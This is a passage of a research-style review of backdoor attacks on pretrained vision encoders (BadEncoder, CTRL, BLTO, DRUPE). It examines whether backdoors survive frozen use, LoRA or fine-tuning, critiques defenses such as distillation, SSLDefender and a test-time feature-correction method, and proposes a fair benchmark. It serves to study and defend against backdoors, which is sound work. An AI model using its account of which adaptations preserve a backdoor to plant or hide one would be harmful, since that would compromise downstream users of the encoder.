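The developers of some popular encoders recommend using them frozen, so an attack that works only on a frozen encoder can still do real damage. Meta presents the features of DINOv2, a self-supervised encoder, as good enough to use without fine-tuning. LLaVA, an early open vision-language model, connected a CLIP image encoder to a language model. Its developers trained the connection and the language model but left the encoder frozen, although the developers of many later vision-language models train the encoder too. In digital pathology, a slide can contain thousands of image tiles, so users often run a frozen encoder over the tiles once, store the features and train a small model on them.

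Full fine-tuning makes more sense for masked autoencoders. He and colleagues found that it made these encoders about 11 points more accurate than linear probing did. Jin and colleagues, who studied aerial and satellite images, assumed that the victim fine-tunes the whole network.

These are recommendations and design choices, so we can't infer from them what share of users freeze their encoders. The term "fine-tune" can also mislead readers. *Can Distillation Mitigate Backdoor Attacks in Pre-trained Encoders?* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2024) describes users who fine-tune downstream classifiers on a released encoder. Its experiments train a classifier with two hidden layers, and it describes no downstream updates to the encoder. Someone who reads that a backdoor "survives fine-tuning" should first check which weights changed.

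### From frozen features to full fine-tuning

The table orders the main methods by how much they change the encoder. The results come from different attacks and datasets, so the percentages can't be compared across rows.

| Method | What changes in the encoder | Example result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nearest-neighbor search | Nothing | BLTO on CIFAR-10: ASR 91.3% |
| Linear or small nonlinear classifier | Nothing | BadEncoder on STL10: ASR 99.8% |
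| Prompt tuning | Learned inputs are added, but the weights stay fixed | No comparable figure |
| LoRA | Small trained additions to fixed weights | Poison-then-Hide on SVHN: ASR 55.0% |
| Tuning the last layers | Only those layers | Latent Backdoor on faces: 100%, or 0% if the tuning starts too early in the network |
| Linear probing, then full fine-tuning | All weights, but features may move little | Measured on clean encoders only |
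| Full fine-tuning | All weights | CTRL 71.7%, BadEncoder 12.7% |

A nearest-neighbor classifier has no weights to train, so it can't learn to ignore a feature that the trigger shares with the target class. A linear classifier could learn to ignore such a feature, but training on clean images doesn't penalize relying on it. A small nonlinear classifier can draw a tighter boundary around the target class, but this helps only if triggered images fall outside the boundary, and the training data contain no triggered images to help place it.

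It is harder to predict whether a backdoor will survive prompt tuning. In a vision transformer, the user adds a few learned vectors to the sequence of image patches and trains only those vectors and a classifier. The encoder's weights stay fixed, but its features change because the new vectors interact with the patches at every layer. The backdoor stays in the weights, but the prompt might strengthen or weaken its effect on the output. *BadBone* (2026) is about attacks on encoders that users adapt in this way.

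Adapters are small trained networks inserted between an encoder's fixed layers. LoRA instead works inside a layer. If the layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W with d rows and d columns, LoRA changes the output to

W·x + B·(A·x)

Here A has r rows and d columns, B has d rows and r columns, and r is small. With d = 768 and r = 8, LoRA trains 12,288 numbers for this layer, about 2% of the 589,824 in W. The correction is always a combination of B's eight columns, so it can change the layer's output along only eight of 768 independent directions. To directly cancel the trigger's pull toward the target class, the correction would have to point in the opposite direction, and training on clean images does little to steer it there.

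Another way to suppress a backdoor is to strengthen the ordinary features until they outweigh the trigger, as in the earlier laptop example. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) looks for conditions under which LoRA can do this in language models. It reports that models forget more of a backdoor under full fine-tuning than under LoRA, and argues that the low rank of LoRA's update isn't enough to explain the difference.

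The same ordering is plausible for vision encoders, but the one LoRA run in the table doesn't support it, because its ASR was about the same as after full fine-tuning. However, that attack was built to survive full fine-tuning, which therefore removed little of the backdoor that LoRA could have preserved.

If the user tunes only the last layers, whether the backdoor survives depends on where in the network the trigger and the target class become similar. Li and colleagues cut off a contrastively poisoned encoder at different depths and found the attack almost at full strength one stage before the end, so retraining only the last stage may leave much of the backdoor in place. The same may not hold for BadEncoder.

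Linear probing followed by fine-tuning may be the riskiest way to train all the weights, since Kumar and colleagues found that it changes a clean encoder's features far less than ordinary fine-tuning does.

### Distilling a new encoder

A user who distrusts an encoder can also replace it through distillation, which trains a new network (the student) to imitate the old one (the teacher) on clean images. These images don't contain the trigger, so the student isn't directly trained to copy the teacher's response to it.

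Saha and colleagues used a version of distillation that needs no labels. The teacher compares each image with a random set of reference images, and the method turns these similarities into probabilities. If the teacher gives a photo 70% for a reference image of a dog, 20% for one of a cat and 10% for one of a car, training pushes the student to match those probabilities. The student learns which images resemble each other without copying the teacher's weights.

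Distillation on clean images equal to 25% of the dataset reduced false positives from 1,683 to 38, or from 34.0% of non-target test images to 0.8%, and lowered accuracy by about five points. For ImageNet-100, 25% is about 32,000 images. For a billion-image collection it would be 250 million, and the user would again have to know that the images were clean. A provider who distilled a smaller encoder on the original, poisoned data would expose the new encoder to the trigger and might pass on the backdoor.

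Against BLTO, distillation did much less, lowering the ASR only from 90.3% to 81.1%.

Han and colleagues tested more versions of the idea. They pretrained ResNet-18 encoders on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR, attacked them with BadEncoder or Saha and colleagues' patch attack, and used STL10, GTSRB and SVHN as downstream tasks. The defender had 2,500 clean images, equal to 5% of the pretraining data. Han and colleagues made the patch attack stronger than usual by moving more than half of the target class's downstream images into the pretraining data.

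The defender fine-tuned the poisoned encoder on the clean images, then used the fine-tuned encoder as the teacher. The table shows results for three choices of student, averaged over the three downstream tasks.

| Encoder used downstream | BadEncoder: ASR | BadEncoder: clean accuracy | Patch: ASR | Patch: clean accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poisoned, no defense | 99.2% | 75.9% | 62.0% | 72.8% |
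| Poisoned, then fine-tuned on clean images | 21.6% | 68.0% | 13.9% | 69.8% |
| Student that starts as the poisoned encoder | 27.5% | 69.5% | 9.3% | 70.7% |
| Student first pretrained on the clean images | 15.3% | 68.8% | 8.9% | 70.2% |
| Student that starts from random weights | 17.5% | 70.2% | 5.9% | 69.5% |

Distillation works here, but fine-tuning the encoder alone already achieved more than 90% of the drop that the best overall student did. (Han and colleagues prefer the student pretrained on clean images, after weighing ASR against accuracy.)

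Averaged over both attacks, the preferred version cut the ASR from 80.6% to 12.1%. The abstract gives a smaller drop, from 80.87% to 27.51%, but it seems to compare a starting value averaged over both attacks with a final value for BadEncoder alone.

Even the remaining ASR may not come from a backdoor. Han and colleagues' tables have no clean-encoder baseline, but Jia and colleagues' baselines for BadEncoder on the same three tasks average about 18%, close to the distilled encoders' ASR. Han and colleagues attribute the high ASR on SVHN to the extra digits that clutter its images. A simpler explanation is that the target digit is very common. Students that started from random weights still had an ASR of 27% to 36% there. The patch attack's ASR on SVHN was well below this range, so it may have used a different target.

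Unlike the CTRL and BadEncoder experiments, these results allow a comparison of the two types of attacker, because one group put backdoors from both through the same clean training. On STL10, fine-tuning the encoder lowered BadEncoder's ASR from 99.7% to 22.5% and the patch attack's from 37.9% to 13.0%. Measured above the 10% baseline, about 14% of BadEncoder's effect remained and about 11% of the patch's. So a backdoor planted through poisoned data isn't always hard to erase, and CTRL's backdoor may have survived more because of its trigger or gentle fine-tuning than because of the type of attacker. But this fine-tuning used pretraining images and came before the downstream task, so it differs from what an ordinary user does.

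Han and colleagues also tested distillation against three newer attacks. Distillation reduced the ASR from 44.1% to 9.7% for CTRL and from 76.7% to 11.4% for DRUPE, which is designed to keep the features of triggered images statistically close to those of clean ones. For BLTO, the ASR fell only from 52.5% to 41.0%.

They suggest that BLTO's optimization entangles the trigger with ordinary features, which makes the two hard to separate. I think the explanation could be simpler. BLTO's trigger often works on CIFAR-10 without a backdoor. If that is happening here, the trigger should work on a clean student too, and distillation may have little to remove from the weights. Testing images with BLTO's trigger on a clean encoder would show how much of the remaining 41% has this cause.

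### Cleaning the encoder before use

In *SSLDefender*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues try to remove the backdoor from the encoder itself. They first search for a pattern that makes the encoder give unrelated images similar features, because a backdoor trigger has this effect. They then retrain the encoder to give each image similar features with and without that pattern.

The second step alone could damage the encoder. An encoder that gave every image the same features would satisfy it perfectly. The method therefore also compares the encoder with a teacher, which is a copy fine-tuned on clean images. The loss is

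α·D(clean, triggered) + β·D(clean, teacher's clean)

Here D measures the distance between two sets of features, and α and β set the balance between the two terms. In a test with BadEncoder, the ASR without the second term was 0.9%, but clean accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%. Without the first term, accuracy held up but the ASR was still 65.3%.

The defender needs a small set of clean, unlabeled images. On a CIFAR-10 encoder pretrained with BYOL, the full method reduced BadEncoder's ASR from 99.0% to 1.9%, with clean accuracy at 84.1%. If the roughly 16% of images misclassified at that accuracy were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, each class would receive about 1.8% of the images, so the remaining ASR looks like ordinary error.

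The recovered pattern has to have an effect similar to the real trigger's. Random patterns left the ASR at 41.4% or higher. The method also worked against a faint frequency-based trigger, cutting its ASR on CIFAR-10 from 89.8% to 0.6%.

Their fine-tuning baseline is adapted to work without labels, using BYOL's training method and the small clean set, so it isn't the full fine-tuning that matters to most users. It lowered BadEncoder's ASR to 13.3%, but it also lowered clean accuracy from 83.2% to 50.2%. A user with labels would train the encoder and the classifier on the actual task, and would reject a result that lost 33 points of accuracy. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether special cleaning would remove more of the backdoor than ordinary fine-tuning.

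Zhang, Zhu and colleagues found that label-free tuning cut the ASR of BadEncoder, their baseline, from almost 100% to 10.7% with CIFAR-10 for pretraining and STL10 downstream. This conflicts with their broad claim that a downstream classifier still carries the backdoor even if the victim fine-tunes the encoder on other clean data. They also describe BadEncoder as highly vulnerable to retraining on a few clean samples, which agrees with Sha and colleagues' findings.

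### Correcting the features at test time

*The Platonic Defense* leaves the encoder's weights unchanged and repairs its features each time someone submits an image. It relies on the tendency of large, separately trained encoders to represent the same images as similar. If a suspect encoder places a laptop photo among Rottweilers while two trusted encoders place it among laptops, something is probably wrong with the suspect encoder.

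The defender runs clean images through the suspect encoder and the trusted encoders, adds noise to the suspect encoder's features, and trains a network to restore them using the trusted encoders' features. At test time, this network moves the suspect encoder's features toward values consistent with the trusted ones, and the classifier receives the corrected features.

The main test covered seven attacks on a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet with DINO, using linear probing and two trusted encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP2. The average attack success rate (ASR) fell from 99.2% to 3.4%, and clean accuracy didn't drop. Chen and colleagues' patched-panda attack was the hardest to defend against, with a remaining ASR of about 18%. Average accuracy on triggered images rose from 0.6% to 66.5%, so the defense mostly restored the right answer instead of replacing one error with another.

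Without the defense, the attacks in this test were much stronger than in most published data-poisoning results. The attacker is assumed to control pretraining and then release the encoder, even for attacks designed to work through poisoned data. That makes it a demanding test of the defense, but its 99.2% isn't an estimate of what poisoned web images could do.

The main comparison includes only other test-time defenses and has no full fine-tuning baseline. Fine-tuning the encoder would change its features, so the user would probably have to retrain the correction network.

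The defense depends heavily on its trusted encoders being clean. In one experiment with four trusted encoders, the ASR was zero when all were clean. Backdooring SigLIP2 alone raised it to 25.7%, while backdooring any one of the others left it at zero. Backdooring both DINOv2 and SigLIP2 raised it to 70.3%.

A user could instead discard the suspect encoder and use one of the trusted ones. The defense makes more sense if the suspect encoder has learned something the others haven't, such as useful features for a particular kind of medical scan. But then the trusted encoders may not represent those images well enough to correct its features, and the ImageNet test doesn't cover that case.

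### A fair test

None of these three defense papers compares its method with ordinary, supervised full fine-tuning of the same poisoned encoder. A fair test of what survives adaptation could use CIFAR-10 for pretraining, with "truck" as the target class:

1. Pretrain five clean encoders and five encoders poisoned with CTRL, using one recipe and different random seeds. Add BadEncoder to copies of the five clean ones.
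2. Adapt copies of all 15 encoders by nearest-neighbor search, linear probing, LoRA, tuning the last block, probing followed by full fine-tuning, and direct full fine-tuning.
3. Do this with 500 and 5,000 labeled images from both CIFAR-10 and STL10, and with 50,000 from CIFAR-10.
4. Try several learning rates for each trained method and choose the one with the best accuracy on clean validation images.
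5. Measure clean accuracy, ASR and flip rate at two trigger strengths, and subtract what each trigger does to the clean encoders under the same adaptation.

This gives 450 classifiers. Trying five learning rates for each of the five trained methods brings the number of runs to 1,950, but only ten of the encoders need full pretraining.

The experimenter should choose the learning rate by clean validation accuracy, not ASR, because a real user doesn't know the trigger and would pick the rate that gives the best classifier. Several rates often give nearly the same accuracy, but the ASR could differ a lot among them, so the experimenter should report it for every rate within, say, one point of the best accuracy. If a backdoor survives at some of those rates and vanishes at others, a user can't tell from clean validation data which rates remove it.

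The methods should also be compared on the same encoder, not only by their averages. Suppose five CTRL encoders trained with different seeds have ASRs of 85%, 55%, 70%, 90% and 60% when frozen, and full fine-tuning lowers these to 70%, 42%, 58%, 74% and 46%. The average drop is 14 points, which could easily be missed if each method were tested on different encoders, because the frozen ASRs span 35 points. Within each encoder, the drop is between 12 and 16 points, so five seeds are enough to see it clearly.

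The test should also include a third downstream dataset without trucks and measure the excess loss of accuracy on it. To judge a defense as well, the experimenter should give it the same clean images as the full fine-tuning run. If the defense doesn't use labels, the experimenter should also try cleaning the encoder and then fine-tuning it, since many users would do both.
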